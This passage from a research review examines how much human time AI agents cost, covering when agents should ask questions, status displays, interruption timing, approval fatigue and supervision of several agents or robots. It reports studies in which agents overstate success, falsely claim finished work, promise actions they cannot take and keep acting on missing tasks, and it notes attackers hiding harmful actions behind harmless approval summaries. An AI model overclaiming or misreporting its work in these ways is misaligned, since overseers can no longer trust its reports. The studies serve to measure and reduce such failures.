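Pu and colleagues also changed what Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told about its user. When the instructions described someone in a live session waiting to answer, the agent asked 266 questions in 300 runs, and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points over its score without questions. When they described a busy executive to be interrupted only if a guess would lead to a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. At the bookkeeper's 5 minutes per question, the extra 142 questions would take 710 minutes, or about 2.4 minutes per job. That would be time well spent for 9 points on most jobs that take a person an hour, but the simulated user had no other work to get back to, so the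 study could not measure how much the interruptions would burden a real user.

Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase in a request, such as "the file", often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption, while deleting the information altogether could make the gap easier to notice.

An agent can also notice that information is missing and say nothing. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) tested an extreme case by replacing the task description with an unreadable placeholder and letting models either act or ask for information. Agents kept acting, some even after writing in their reasoning that the task was missing.

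#### Its own failures

Agents also tend to overestimate how well their work is going. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), three coding agents that solved 35, 22 and 27 percent of their tasks all overestimated their chances of success, both before starting and after finishing. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chances from the task description alone. On one set of tasks, the best-calibrated model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 points, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set, the models' predictions fell by less than their success rates, so the gaps grew by 2 to 3 points. An agent that asks for help only when it expects to fail will therefore ask too rarely, and slightly more so on difficult work.

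Agents show the same optimism when they report finished work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared what agents claimed with the state of the system they had worked on. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, agents that explicitly signalled completion reported success in 75.8 percent of their failures. In *From Language to Action* (2026), language models controlled a simulated robot, and every model that failed at least once judged some of its failures to be successes. Misreported actions made up 10.3 percent of the failures that Mittal and colleagues collected from Reddit.

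Such reports are often half true, which makes them harder to catch. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3 percent of the unfaithful claims it studied overstated what the work had achieved. One agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the serious findings. But the page still requested 100 results each time, so the new default was never used. A user who checked only whether the agent had edited the limit would have believed the report.

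Agents report less reliably while working than at the end of a task. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), agents included a required report in their final reply 99 percent of the time, but included a required status sentence while working 43.7 percent of the time. Removing a tool the agent needed and handing the unfinished step to another system raised false claims of completion from 6.2 to 64.4 percent. Models can also promise actions they cannot carry out. *Empty Commitments* (2026) found such promises in 37.2 percent of responses from four models that had no means of acting later.

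Training may be one reason agents overclaim. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that graders may reward work that looks complete, so that a report admitting partial coverage scores lower than one claiming to have finished. The paper did not test this, though OpenAI has blamed similar graders for false claims by its earlier model o3.

The most promising remedy is to have something other than the agent judge its progress. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found false success in 3 percent of cases where an independent process could verify the agent's actions, against 44 to 52 percent where none could. The two groups involved different kinds of task, so verification may not explain the whole difference. In the invoice job, an ordinary program could count the matched payments and add up the totals, and the bookkeeper could ignore the agent's progress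 reports. A second language model that only reads the agent's report is a weaker check, because the same study found that such judges take confident closing messages as evidence of success.

Training can also improve the agent's estimates of whether it will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded small models when their stated confidence matched the outcome, and their confidence became a usable early warning of failure without hurting their success rate. The models learned to predict which tasks they would fail, but not reliably which attempts at a given task would fail. Their confidence can therefore help decide early which tasks to hand to a person, but not which individual results to check. The results were clear in two text-based game worlds and inconclusive in a test on online shopping.

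### Whether the person notices and understands

An accurate signal still has to reach someone who is probably busy with other work, and she has to understand it. The signal could also add to her workload, since every display takes some attention.

Military researchers have studied how an agent's transparency affects the performance, trust and workload of people who command unmanned vehicles (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016, *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*). *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) summarises two experiments on the same question. More transparent agents could improve operators' performance, and the operators' own ratings suggest that this need not raise their workload. Trust grew with transparency up to a point, but did not grow further when the display also showed uncertainty. That may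 be a good result, since an agent's uncertainty is a reason to rely on it less.

These operators' main job was working with the vehicles, so reading the agent's display was part of their work. The same display would take the bookkeeper's attention away from the budget she has to write.

#### Agents that do not volunteer information

Teammates learn to tell each other things without being asked. Nancy Cooke's group studied this in teams of three who flew a simulated drone and photographed targets. The navigator tells the pilot where to go next, the pilot and the photographer agree on a height and speed, and the photographer reports when the picture is good. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) compared 30 teams over five 40-minute missions. The pilot was a computer program in some teams, a novice in others, and in the rest an experimenter who followed a script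 for requesting and passing on information at the right moment. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) is the journal account of this comparison.

Teams with the program scored 293 on average and teams with a novice 249, a difference that was not statistically significant. Teams with the scripted expert scored 398. Teams with the program gave the fewest status updates, at 14.9, compared with 19.3 in teams with the novice and 25.5 in teams with the expert. People also repeated requests more often in teams with the program (0.71 against 0.41 with the expert), though less than once in either case. In the novice teams, questions about other members' status fell from 14.2 in the first mission to 7.4 in the last, perhaps because people had begun to volunteer the answers. In teams with the program, the number stayed between 5 and 6, which Cooke and colleagues interpret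 as a sign that the team's coordination never matured.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of volunteering information, because the program also flew worse than the novices, its teammates had to phrase their messages to fit a template so it could understand them, and the expert's advantage came partly from asking good questions. The report gives no workload results for these teams, so it shows that an uncommunicative agent can slow its team down, but not how much more effort its teammates spent.

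An earlier experiment by the same group shows a difficulty in measuring that effort. All 20 teams had a human pilot, but the researchers told half of them that the pilot was a computer. By the last mission, those teams reported a lower workload on a version of the NASA-TLX and rated the pilot more highly. People's beliefs about a partner can evidently change how demanding the work feels, even when the partner is the same.

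#### Sidekick: colours, summaries and a pause

*Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of status signals for someone busy with other work. Their system sits on top of an agent that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Chang and colleagues first surveyed people who use generative AI. Many described switching to other work while a tool ran and then going back to check on it, and one kept checking to avoid losing their flow.

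Sidekick keeps a small, colour-coded window on the screen with a one-sentence summary and a screenshot. After every action, a language model compares the screen before and after to judge whether the action had its intended effect. The window starts green and turns yellow after more than 3 consecutive errors, orange after more than 6 and red after more than 8, when the agent pauses. When the user returns to the agent, Sidekick replays the agent's actions with narration and highlighted screenshots, and the agent waits until the replay ends. While the user watches the agent live, Sidekick also speaks the agent's reasoning aloud and marks its clicks on the screen.

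Thirty people did two-digit sums while an agent copied students' scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers instructed the agent to plant two errors in each column of 16 entries. Each sum earned 1 point, each correct entry earned 3, and each wrong entry lost 12. Each person worked alone in two eight-minute sessions and with the agent in six, two for each of three interfaces: an ordinary chat window, a chat window with a side display showing text summaries and a colour that never changed, and Sidekick.

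| Average per session | Working alone | Chat | Chat and side text | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 115 | 148 | 139 | 162 |
| Spreadsheet score | | 79 | 69 | 98 |
| Errors in the spreadsheet | | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Task switches | | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Seconds watching the agent per switch | | 12.8 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 64 | 53 | 56 | 54 |

Sidekick roughly halved the errors compared with both other interfaces, a significant difference, and arithmetic scores did not differ. Total scores were significantly higher with Sidekick than with side text, but only marginally higher than with plain chat (p = 0.079). Participants also rated Sidekick better than both for multitasking and for catching errors in time.

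Sidekick did not measurably reduce participants' effort compared with the other two interfaces. All three lowered the workload score by 7 to 11 points relative to working alone, with no measurable difference between them in workload, number of switches, or time spent watching. Multiplying the averages for switches and watching time gives about 170 seconds of watching per session with chat and 108 with Sidekick, so Sidekick may reduce watching time, but 30 people were too few to establish this. The study does show better work with no measurable increase in effort, which matters to a bookkeeper who would otherwise find the mistakes later.

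The benefit depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. Correcting a wrong entry was worth 15 points, so 1.2 fewer errors account for about 18 of the 19.5 points by which Sidekick beat chat on the spreadsheet. If a wrong entry had scored nothing, the same correction would have been worth less than 4 points. Chang and colleagues set the penalty high because people in their pilot studies overlooked errors when it was smaller.

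It is also unclear which part of Sidekick helped, because the study tested all the features together. Twenty-one participants credited the colours, but the colour changes only after four failed actions in a row. Two wrong scores in a column may never produce that, so the replays and summaries may have done more to expose the planted errors. Any fixed threshold can also give the wrong signal. An agent that failed three times, succeeded once and failed three times again would stay green, and one that was about to recover after a fourth failure would turn yellow unnecessarily. Chang and colleagues chose the thresholds from errors they saw while developing the prototype, so another agent or job would need different ones.

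The side display did no better than plain chat, and unlike chat, it did not significantly beat working alone. One participant said its unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine", and another could not do a sum and read the text at the same time. A status display can therefore be worse than none if it looks the same whether or not the agent is in trouble. Some participants also criticised Sidekick, including one who found that it split their attention and would have preferred a simple colour cue on request.

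Two-digit sums are also unusually easy to return to, since each takes seconds and leaves nothing to remember. People switched a dozen times per session with every interface, and each switch would take far more time from someone who needs 4 minutes to get back into a budget. The agent was also weaker than current ones, and one participant put its accuracy at roughly 80 percent. A better agent would make fewer errors for the display to reveal, and people might look at the display less often and miss the errors that remained.

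## Deciding when to interrupt

A bookkeeper spent 6 minutes answering six questions from her agent and 24 minutes getting back into the budget she was writing. On average, each question took 1 minute to answer and 4 minutes of resumption time, the time a person needs to get back into their own work after an interruption. Better wording can shorten only the answering time. Resumption time depends largely on what she is doing when a question arrives, so the agent can save her more time by waiting for a better moment or by asking several questions together.

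### Getting back to work

Experiments usually measure the time between closing an interruption and the first useful action on the original task. Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, measured it for 12 people who planned routes, edited documents and sorted emails. Occasionally a news article covered the screen, and they had to choose a title for it before continuing. Earlier measurements of people's pupils, which widen under mental load, had shown where in each task the load was lowest and highest. People interrupted at a low point, such as just after dropping an email into its folder, took 2.1 seconds on average to resume. They took 6.7 seconds at a high point, such as between selecting an email and starting to drag it, and 5.7 seconds at a random moment.

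The low points were usually only a few seconds away from the other moments, so a system would not have to hold a message for long to find one. A pupil tracker isn't essential either. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, had 25 people watch recordings of everyday computer tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began. They predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be the boundaries most viewers agreed on, and tested this on 16 other people. Annoyance was 56 percent higher at the predicted worst moments than at the best ones, frustration 49 percent and time pressure 55 percent. The timing had no significant effect on how long the task took or how quickly people resumed it, though the log recorded times only to the second and could have missed small differences.

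Other experiments mostly agree. Bailey and Konstan (2006) compared interruptions during and between short tasks, and found that holding a message until the gap made it much less disruptive. Powers (2019), in *Examining the Effects of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies*, varied the number of interruptions and the kind of boundary where they occurred, and found only partial support for the effects she had predicted. People probably mind an interruption less at a natural pause, but the evidence that they also lose less time is weaker.

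A few seconds is also far less than the bookkeeper's 4 minutes. The laboratory tasks were short and left little to remember, and a person can make a first click well before she has recovered her train of thought. Delays are longer outside the laboratory. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged people's work on their own computers along with the email and instant-message alerts they received. People often took many minutes to return to the disrupted task, partly because they drifted into other programs first. Four minutes is plausible for a half-written budget, but anyone using the figure to choose an agent should time a few real interruptions first.

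Sometimes people never return to the task that was interrupted. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, recounts how an air traffic controller interrupted a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit during the preflight checklist. The crew did not return to the checklist, took off with the flaps in the wrong position and crashed. Measures of resumption time would miss this harm because the crew never resumed the checklist.

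### Four ways to deliver a question

McFarlane describes four ways an agent can deliver a question. The table applies them to the invoice job and gives the main strengths and weaknesses he found in an experiment.

| Method | In the invoice job | Among the best for | Among the worst for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The question covers the budget until she answers it | Prompt and complete answers | Wrong answers, number of switches between tasks |
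| Negotiated | A small signal appears, and she opens the question when she likes | Accuracy on the main task, users' preference | Prompt and complete answers |
| Mediated | Another program judges how busy she is and holds the question until she is free | Efficiency on the main task, complete answers | Predictability |
| Scheduled | Questions arrive at fixed times, such as 11 and 3 o'clock | Number of switches between tasks | Accuracy on the main task, prompt answers |

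Thirty-six people played a video game in which stretcher-bearers had to catch diplomats jumping from a building and bounce each one three times to safety. During each round of four and a half minutes, the player also received 80 small puzzles that involved matching shapes or colours. In the immediate version, each puzzle covered the game, which kept running underneath. The negotiated version announced each puzzle with a brief flash and let players switch between the puzzles and the game as they wished. The mediated version counted the diplomats in the air and held the puzzles back while there were many. The scheduled version showed the accumulated puzzles at 25-second intervals.

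McFarlane concluded that negotiation was the best method overall, but that the immediate method was best when small delays in answering matter a great deal. Seventeen of the 36 people preferred negotiation, but nine ranked it third or last. People also tended to save more diplomats with the method they preferred, which is a reason to let each user choose.

The ranking probably doesn't fully carry over to office work. A puzzle arrived every 3.4 seconds on average, far more often than any tolerable agent would ask questions, and the game kept running during interruptions. Under the scheduled method, about seven puzzles had built up by each switch, and diplomats fell to the ground while the player solved them. A budget doesn't change while the bookkeeper answers a batch of questions, so scheduling should suit her better than it suited the players. The advantage of choosing when to respond seems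 more likely to hold, since it doesn't depend on the game.

The mediated method needs a program that can estimate how busy the bookkeeper is. McFarlane's version only had to count diplomats. In *From Lab to Field*, Maleck and Gross (2026) describe systems that use models of the task, signs that a person is available, or pupil size, and note that tracking pupils raises privacy problems. A simpler sign might be enough for the bookkeeper's agent, such as her saving and closing the budget.

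Holding questions back can lead people to check on the agent more often. *Notifications and Awareness* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2010) recorded office workers' computer use for two weeks. Turning off email alerts helped some people concentrate, but others interrupted themselves more often to check for new messages. If the bookkeeper doesn't know whether her agent is stuck, she may start opening its file again, and the time she saves on answering questions would go to watching the agent. With a quiet count of waiting questions in the corner of her screen, she could see that nothing is urgent.

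### Ask now, ask later or guess

The previous section's rule was to ask when p × R, the chance of a wrong guess times the minutes needed to repair it, is more than a question costs her. With that cost split into its two parts, the agent should interrupt her when

p × R > A + S

Suppose that a wrong guess about a supplier would take 40 minutes to repair, and that interrupting the user to ask would take 5. If the chance of a mistake is 0.3, guessing takes 12 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. If the chance is 0.1, guessing takes 4 minutes on average, so the agent should not interrupt. It could still ask at a natural pause. If the user would then need only 1 minute to get back to work, asking would take 2 minutes in total, which is less than the 4 for guessing.

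Asking questions in batches saves time because she has to get back to work only once, so six questions asked together take 6A + S. Once she has stopped to answer one question, each additional question takes only A, so it is worth adding any question for which p × R is more than 1 minute, including many that would not justify an interruption of their own. The agent should keep a list of its questions, interrupt for the first one that meets the full rule, and ask the rest at the same time.

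#### What waiting costs

Waiting has a price too, and it depends on what the agent does in the meantime. If it carries on with its guess, there is more to redo when the guess turns out wrong. Let g be the minutes of extra repair that each minute of waiting adds in that case, w the time until the next pause, and S′ the resumption cost at the pause. Asking now is better than waiting when

p × g × w > S − S′

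Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of guessing wrong on the question (p = 0.3), and each minute spent on a wrong guess adds half a minute of repair. If she needs 4 minutes to resume her work after an interruption now but 1 minute after one at a pause, waiting saves her 3 minutes. The expected repair reaches 3 minutes when the pause is 20 minutes away (0.3 × 0.5 × 20 = 3). The agent should therefore wait if she will finish a section of the budget in ten minutes. If she has just started a two-hour meeting, it should have asked before she went in.

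If the agent sets the doubtful payments aside and matches the others, g is close to zero and she loses almost nothing by waiting until the work runs out or the deadline approaches. If it stops, she loses time only when she has to sit and wait for the result. Jobs that can't be divided this way need earlier questions. Li and colleagues found that agents passed far fewer programming tasks when they could ask questions only while coding than when they asked beforehand, so a late answer may also help less because the agent uses it badly.

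The rule still depends on the agent's own estimate of p, which tends to be too low. Designers can correct for this by comparing the agent's past estimates with its past mistakes and raising its estimates to match. The agent also has to guess R and S, but the bookkeeper could tell it both, for example by saying which suppliers are a nuisance to correct and when she will be busy.

#### Whether the person agrees that it was worth it

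Eric Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft Research began building systems based on this kind of comparison in the late 1990s. Their programs estimated how much a message would disrupt someone and weighed that against the harm of delaying it. Ece Kamar, Ya'akov Gal and Barbara Grosz then tested whether people value an agent's interruptions the way a program would calculate their value, using a game in which a partner could interrupt to exchange useful information. People were more likely to accept an interruption when it brought the team a larger benefit. When the benefit was less clear, their judgement also depended on whether they thought the partner was a person or a computer.

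An agent can correctly calculate that it should interrupt and still annoy its user, who can't see the calculation. The bookkeeper may dismiss "Is this an instalment?" as trivial, unaware that the answer applies to 40 payments. The agent could include the number of payments in its question: "I have 40 payments from this supplier that may be instalments. Are they?" This adds a few seconds to A but lets her judge whether to answer now.

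### Waits that are too short to use

An agent that takes a few minutes over each reply can break up someone's day even if it never asks a question. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) call these gaps "micro-waits" in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*. They interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents regularly, most of them several times a day. Ten often stayed to watch the agent, which sometimes let them catch an error but often felt like wasted time. Eleven had switched to other work, and seven had picked up a phone or opened social media. The main difficulty was that they couldn't tell how long a wait would last. One said a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

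How common such waits are depends on the product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in its coding agent, Claude Code, lasted about 45 seconds, measured from when the agent starts working until it stops. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A 45-second wait is too short for someone who needs 4 minutes to get into her budget, but a 45-minute wait is long enough if she knows in advance that she has it. For waits between these lengths, an agent can help by giving a rough finishing time, or by doing several short jobs in one run so that she waits once.

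The researchers also built Sidecar (unrelated to Sidekick, the status display described earlier), a second chat beside the main one for use while the agent works. It can read what the agent is doing but cannot act on the work. It lists decisions the agent made without instruction and suggests directions to explore, and the user can ask it questions or draft the next request there. In a study, 16 people prototyped a web application and generated a video. They spent less time away from the task with Sidecar than without it, and their attention felt less fragmented. Some noticed gaps in their instructions that they would otherwise have found only in the finished work.

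Participants also reported a higher mental workload with Sidecar. They welcomed some of the extra thinking, but they had to work out what the suggestions meant and how they related to the main conversation, especially when a suggestion looked several steps ahead. Sidecar therefore replaced idle time with effort, and one interviewee said that "not every window of time needs to be filled with a system". The effort is worthwhile if catching a gap early prevents half an hour of repair, but not if the person would rather have rested.

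### When the person interrupts the agent

People also interrupt agents. Because people choose when to do so, they are less likely to lose their place in other work, but they usually have to watch the agent to notice a problem.

Anthropic found that people with about 10 sessions of Claude Code interrupted it in 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9 percent. The share of sessions in which people let the agent act without approving anything also rose with experience, from roughly 20 percent to over 40 percent. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, with beginners approving each action in advance and so having little reason to interrupt, and experienced users letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes wrong.

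Claude Code also stops of its own accord. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These were the commonest reasons on each side:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
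| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Nearly a quarter of the agent's stops were for access or approval, much of which people could probably settle before the work starts. Almost a third of the interruptions by people supplied context or corrections that the agent had not obtained by asking, and better questions might prevent these. The figures can't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments, as Anthropic acknowledges, and Claude itself sorted the reasons into categories. They also come from a company describing its own product, and nearly all of the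 use was in software development.

#### Predicting when someone will step in

If people intervene at predictable points, an agent could ask at those points and otherwise keep working. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people doing 400 web tasks with an agent they could pause or override at any step. People stepped in to correct mistakes, to enforce preferences they had not fully stated, and to get past parts of websites that the agent could not handle. For example, someone who asked the agent to buy toothpaste might think to specify a brand only after seeing the agent choose the wrong one.

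Participants fell into four groups. The first rarely intervened. The second intervened late and then finished the job themselves. The third intervened often and passed control back and forth with the agent. The fourth made short, early corrections and returned control to the agent. A question that suits someone in the fourth group may annoy someone in the first.

The researchers then trained language models to predict, at each step, whether the person was about to intervene. The best one was right in 85.3 percent of steps, but people intervened in only about one step in seven, so a model that always predicted "no" was right just as often. The trained model predicted interventions better than the larger general models it was compared with, but its F1 score for interventions, which combines how many it found with how many of its alarms were correct, was only 0.30 out of 1.

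Even so, people rated the agent higher when it used such predictions to decide when to ask. Across six questions about control, effort and usefulness, 16 people gave it ratings that averaged 36.8 percent higher than an earlier group's ratings of the same agent without the predictions. Only four of the 16 had used both versions, and people were not assigned to versions at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part. The result is promising for asking selectively, but the study compared ratings rather than minutes of human time, so it doesn't show whether the predictions saved people time.

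#### Changing the request halfway

Interrupting an agent saves effort only if the agent uses the correction. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Users Change Their Mind* with 165 tasks on shopping, mapping, forum and software sites. After the agent had done about 60 percent of the work, a simulated user added a requirement, corrected a mistake in the request or withdrew a detail. Each message contained information the agent needed to get the right answer.

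When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in about 55 percent of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 44 percent and Mistral Large 3 in 23 percent. Most successes came within about ten actions of the message, after which the success rate levelled off. A person who corrects an agent can therefore check soon afterwards whether the correction worked, and if it hasn't, waiting longer is unlikely to help.

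Interruptions rarely made the agents do worse. In one to five of the 165 tasks, depending on the model, the agent failed with the added requirement but succeeded without it. The models took about as many actions as before, but some wrote much more text. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced about 1,700 extra tokens per task and Opus 4.5 about 140, and the increase was generally largest in tasks that failed either way. A person who reads along has more to read just when she most wants to know whether the agent has understood.

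The comparison doesn't show how much is lost by making a change late. Zou and colleagues compared the interrupted agents with agents that worked from the incomplete or mistaken request throughout, not with agents that had the right request from the start. The models are also at least a generation old. For now, someone who interrupts an agent should expect to check that it has changed course, and should count that check as part of the effort of interrupting.

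### Too many requests for approval

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command, change a file or spend money. Each request interrupts the user, and unlike an ordinary question, it nearly always gets a yes. People learn this quickly and stop reading the requests, like the practitioners who skimmed their agents' plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the search company Perplexity regard it as a central weakness of per-action approval, and that Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit it by wearing people down with requests or hiding a harmful action behind a harmless summary.

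*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) draws the awkward conclusion that more requests can make an agent less safe. It contrasts a reviewer who gets five requests and reads each one with a reviewer who has clicked through hundreds and approves a malicious action along with the rest. The rule for questions can accommodate this with one more quantity. If c is the chance that the person catches a bad action when asked about it, a request for approval is worth making when

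p × c × R > A + S

and c falls as the requests pile up.

Suppose that an agent takes 200 actions in a session, one of which would delete records that take 600 minutes to restore. If it asks the bookkeeper about all 200 and she clicks through them at 15 seconds each, she spends 50 minutes. By the time the deletion comes up, her chance of catching it may be 0.2, which saves 120 minutes on average, or 70 after subtracting the time spent clicking. Suppose instead that the agent asks only about the five riskiest actions. This takes her 25 minutes, including the time to resume her own work, but she reads each request properly and has a 0.9 chance of catching the deletion if it is among them. Even if the chance that it is among them is only one in five, this saves more time on average (0.2 × 0.9 × 600 = 108 minutes, less 25, or 83). The result depends on these invented figures, and a company would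 have to measure its own.

An overconfident agent judges risk poorly, so it is safer to have it ask before certain kinds of action, such as deleting, paying, or sending something outside the firm. In Anthropic's sample of actions by its customers' agents, only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would make one or two requests per 200 actions.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents erodes the skills that supervision requires, because people who spend their day approving agents' work get less practice at doing that work and judging it critically. They compare this to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. Much of their evidence comes from older automation, from chatbots and from users' own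 accounts, so it is still unclear how quickly skills decline with current agents.

Several of their remedies would also reduce interruptions. An agent can finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes for one review. Automatic checks can handle anything that doesn't need judgement, and clear limits on what the agent may do alone can reserve the person's approval for decisions that do. Other remedies deliberately take more of her time, such as having her write down her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, or do the job unaided now and then to keep in practice. These add to coordination cost today in the hope of avoiding a failure later, so an employer who judges agents only by the minutes they save this month would cut them first.

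Mitchell and colleagues also suggest ways to check whether approvals still reflect careful review. A company can track whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or plant known errors in the agent's work and count how many the reviewer catches. The planted errors would give a direct estimate of c. The researchers acknowledge that this is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff.

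They would probably be less reassured than Anthropic by the behavior of experienced Claude Code users. Interrupting more often suggests that people are still paying some attention, as Anthropic says. But people who have stopped approving actions can interrupt only when they notice a problem, and interruption counts don't include the problems they miss. Planting errors in sessions that run without approval would test the two views better than counting interruptions.

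### Six questions, two interruptions

In the invoice job, the agent can now set doubtful payments aside, carry on with the rest, and ask its six questions in two batches, one halfway through the morning and one at the end. Answering still takes the bookkeeper 6 minutes, but she has to get back into her budget only twice, which takes 8 minutes. The questions take 14 minutes in total instead of 30.

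| Activity | Six separate questions | Two batches |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing | 15 | 15 |
| Watching | 5 | 5 |
| Answering | 30 | 14 |
| Checking | 15 | 15 |
| Repairing | 5 | 5 |
| Total minutes | 70 | 54 |

The agent now takes 54 minutes of her time. That is 11 fewer than the agent that agreed on the goal but never reported or asked, and 4 more than an agent that reports its state and never asks anything. Even when the six questions are batched, answering them takes longer than the 10 minutes of repair they prevent. Suppose two of the questions prevent 8 of those 10 minutes. If the agent asks only those two, together, answering takes 6 minutes, repair rises to 7, and her total falls to 48.

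## Supervising several agents that do or do not coordinate with each other

The fan-out formula assumes that one agent's work does not affect another's. Suppose the bookkeeper runs four agents, which handle supplier invoices, customer payments, staff expenses and the tax return. Each needs 3 minutes of her attention in every 30, so together they need 12. By the formula, she could keep ten such agents busy (27 / 3 + 1 = 10).

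But the four jobs overlap. The invoice agent learns that a supplier has changed its name, the expenses agent finds that an employee paid the same supplier by card, and the tax agent needs both facts. If the agents can't exchange messages, the bookkeeper has to pass the information between them. If each agent has one message for each of the others, she has to relay 4 × 3 = 12 messages. At 2 minutes each, they add 24 minutes to her work, so she would need 36 minutes in every 30.

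The messages multiply faster than the agents. With n agents she needs

3n + 2n(n − 1)

minutes, which is 21 for three agents, 36 for four and 55 for five. Her real limit is therefore three agents. If the agents inform each other and send her one joint report that takes 4 minutes to read, four agents need only 12 + 4 = 16 minutes, and she could manage eight if the report got no longer. The saving depends on how much the jobs overlap. If they required only two messages every half hour, she could pass these on in 4 minutes, as long as it takes to read the report.

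### Three robots that divide a search

Wang and Lewis tested whether robots that coordinate with each other are easier to supervise. They had 14 people who had never controlled robots search simulated damaged buildings for victims with three wheeled robots. Each person did two 20-minute searches, in two buildings with 14 victims each. In the manual search, a robot moved only when the person steered it or gave it waypoints. In the cooperative search, each robot headed for the nearest unexplored area that didn't conflict with another robot's plan. The person could take over a robot at any time, and it resumed exploring afterwards. Only the person could recognise victims and mark them on the map.

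People covered significantly more of the building with cooperating robots (p < 0.004). They also found more victims, but this gain was only marginally significant (p = 0.088).

Wang and Lewis also ran the cooperating robots 32 times without a person, counting a victim as found if it stayed on camera for at least 2 seconds and filled at least a ninth of the small picture. The robots covered about as much ground as they did with a person, but they still needed someone to look at the pictures. They found a median of 5 victims on their own, compared with 7 in one building and 8 in the other when a person took part.

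It is less clear whether cooperation saved effort. Wang and Lewis did not measure workload, and people spent about the same amount of time controlling the robots in both searches. When the robots cooperated, people attended to each one for shorter periods and switched between robots more often (p = 0.027). Eleven of the 14 participants said the robots' teamwork helped, and two said it made things worse.

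People who switched between robots more often also found more victims, although switching takes mental effort. Differences in switching accounted for 54 percent of the variation in victims found with cooperating robots and 37 percent with manually controlled ones. Wang and Lewis think the map helped people keep their bearings, and that looking at moving robots often gave them more chances to notice a victim. More skilled people may also have switched faster and found more victims. Either way, the result probably doesn't apply to work that is harder to return to than a camera picture.

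The experiment also can't show how much of the gain came from coordination. In an earlier account, *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue*, Wang, Lewis and Scerri point out that the cooperating robots could also plan their own paths, which the manual ones could not. To separate the two abilities, the researchers would have needed a third kind of search, in which robots planned their own paths but ignored each other's plans. The earlier account called the gain in victims found significant (p = 0.044) because it used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction.

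### Six robots in pairs

In a later experiment by the same group, nineteen people commanded six simulated robots that depended on each other. Three "explorers" drew the map with laser scanners, and three "inspectors" had cameras. A person could mark a victim only if an inspector saw it in an area that an explorer had already mapped, so someone had to keep the two kinds of robot together.

Each person did three 15-minute searches. In one, the explorers could scan 20 metres ahead. In another, they could scan only 5 metres and had to stay closer to the inspectors. In the third, they again had a 5-metre range, but each explorer automatically followed an inspector.

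Pairing robots reduced the coordination demand for the inspectors (p < 0.001) and the total time people spent controlling robots (p = 0.003), compared with unpaired robots of the same range. With paired robots, people found marginally more victims (p = 0.07) and searched about as much ground. The researchers excluded two participants who failed to do the task properly from the results for victims and area, but apparently not from those for coordination demand.

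The demand for an inspector was almost bound to fall once the explorers steered themselves. The more informative results are that total control time also fell and that people found at least as many victims. These results are good evidence that agents can save a person effort by coordinating with each other, at least when the software can reduce the coordination to a simple rule such as "follow your inspector".

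The researchers expected people with lower coordination demand to find more victims, but found no such relationship. They think people's choices of where to search and which routes to take mattered more. Some of the low demand came from people neglecting robots. One person's demand was only 0.185 for the explorers and 0.06 for the inspectors because the person ignored some of the robots. Another stopped using two robots after five minutes. The bookkeeper with 36 minutes of work in every 30 would also have to drop some of it, and measuring only her coordination time would make this look like an improvement.

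Minimising coordination demand can lead a designer to choose a less effective team. With 20-metre scanners, people searched a larger area (p = 0.007) and found more victims (p = 0.004) than with 5-metre scanners, but the explorers' coordination demand was higher (p = 0.023). The explorers mapped more ground at a time, which gave people more to do with the inspectors.

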